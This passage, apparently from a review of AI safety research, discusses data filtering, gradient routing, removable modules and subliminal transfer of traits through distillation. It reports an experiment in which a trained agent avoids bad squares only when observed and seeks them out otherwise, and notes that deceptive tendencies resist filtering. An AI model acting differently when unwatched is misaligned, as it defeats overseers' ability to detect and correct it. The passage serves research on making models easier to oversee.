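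Filtering can therefore force an attacker to do roughly as much work as teaching the skill to a model that never had it. Making the skill harder to learn than that requires additional measures, such as the obstacles to harmful training that TAR and SEAM create. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression made medicine much harder to learn than filtering alone did, but we can't know whether it did so by entangling medical knowledge with other abilities until someone examines the models' internals.

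### Bad dispositions

Keeping knowledge out of a model protects against misuse more than misalignment. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. A tendency to deceive would be even harder to filter out, because it need not come from any particular set of documents.

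*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how distillation can pass on traits, including misalignment, through text unrelated to those traits when the student shares its teacher's original weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found that such traits pass much less readily between different models. A partly reset student keeps some of its teacher's weights, so it may be more likely to inherit these traits than one trained from scratch.

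Removable parts might help with dispositions too, though the evidence comes from a very simple game. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a grid with two kinds of square, one they wanted it to reach and one they didn't. They could see which kind it had reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when they would be able to see. Ordinary training with rewards taught it to avoid the bad squares when observed and to seek them out otherwise.

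With gradient routing, the researchers used the observed cases to train a separate module for each kind of square, then relied on the module for the good kind. This worked about as well with 5% of squares observed as the other methods did with 30%. But the researchers knew in advance which two behaviours to separate, whereas a developer worried about deception may not know what to look for.

### What a boundary between modules reveals

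With a removable module, an overseer knows where a capability is located and can remove it with little other damage, both of which are usually hard to achieve. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned a module up, the capability returned while performance on other subjects stayed the same. Removing a module mostly made the model worse at predicting a small number of specialised words, which suggests that the module's label was accurate.

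A virology module is still a neural network, so an overseer can know its subject without knowing how it reaches an answer. The rest of the model is no easier to interpret than before, and it may still contain some virology. Cloud and colleagues claim only a "partially-understandable" structure, in which particular regions correspond to known capabilities. To find an unexpected fault, such as a bias against certain loan applicants, the overseer has to search the same way as in any other model.

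Dividing a network may sometimes also make its circuits smaller. Roland and colleagues describe an experiment in which Golechha and others trained networks to form clusters that interact little with one another. The networks had smaller circuits, but the clusters didn't specialise more in particular tasks. An overseer who wants both small circuits and labelled parts might have to train for each separately. Nobody appears to have compared the circuits of a model trained with gradient routing with those of an ordinary model.

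The benefits also go mainly to the developer, who can keep the complete model, switch modules on and off, and test what each one adds. People who download the released version get it with the module already deleted, so they can't inspect that module. To check that the knowledge is gone, they would have to try to teach it back to the model.
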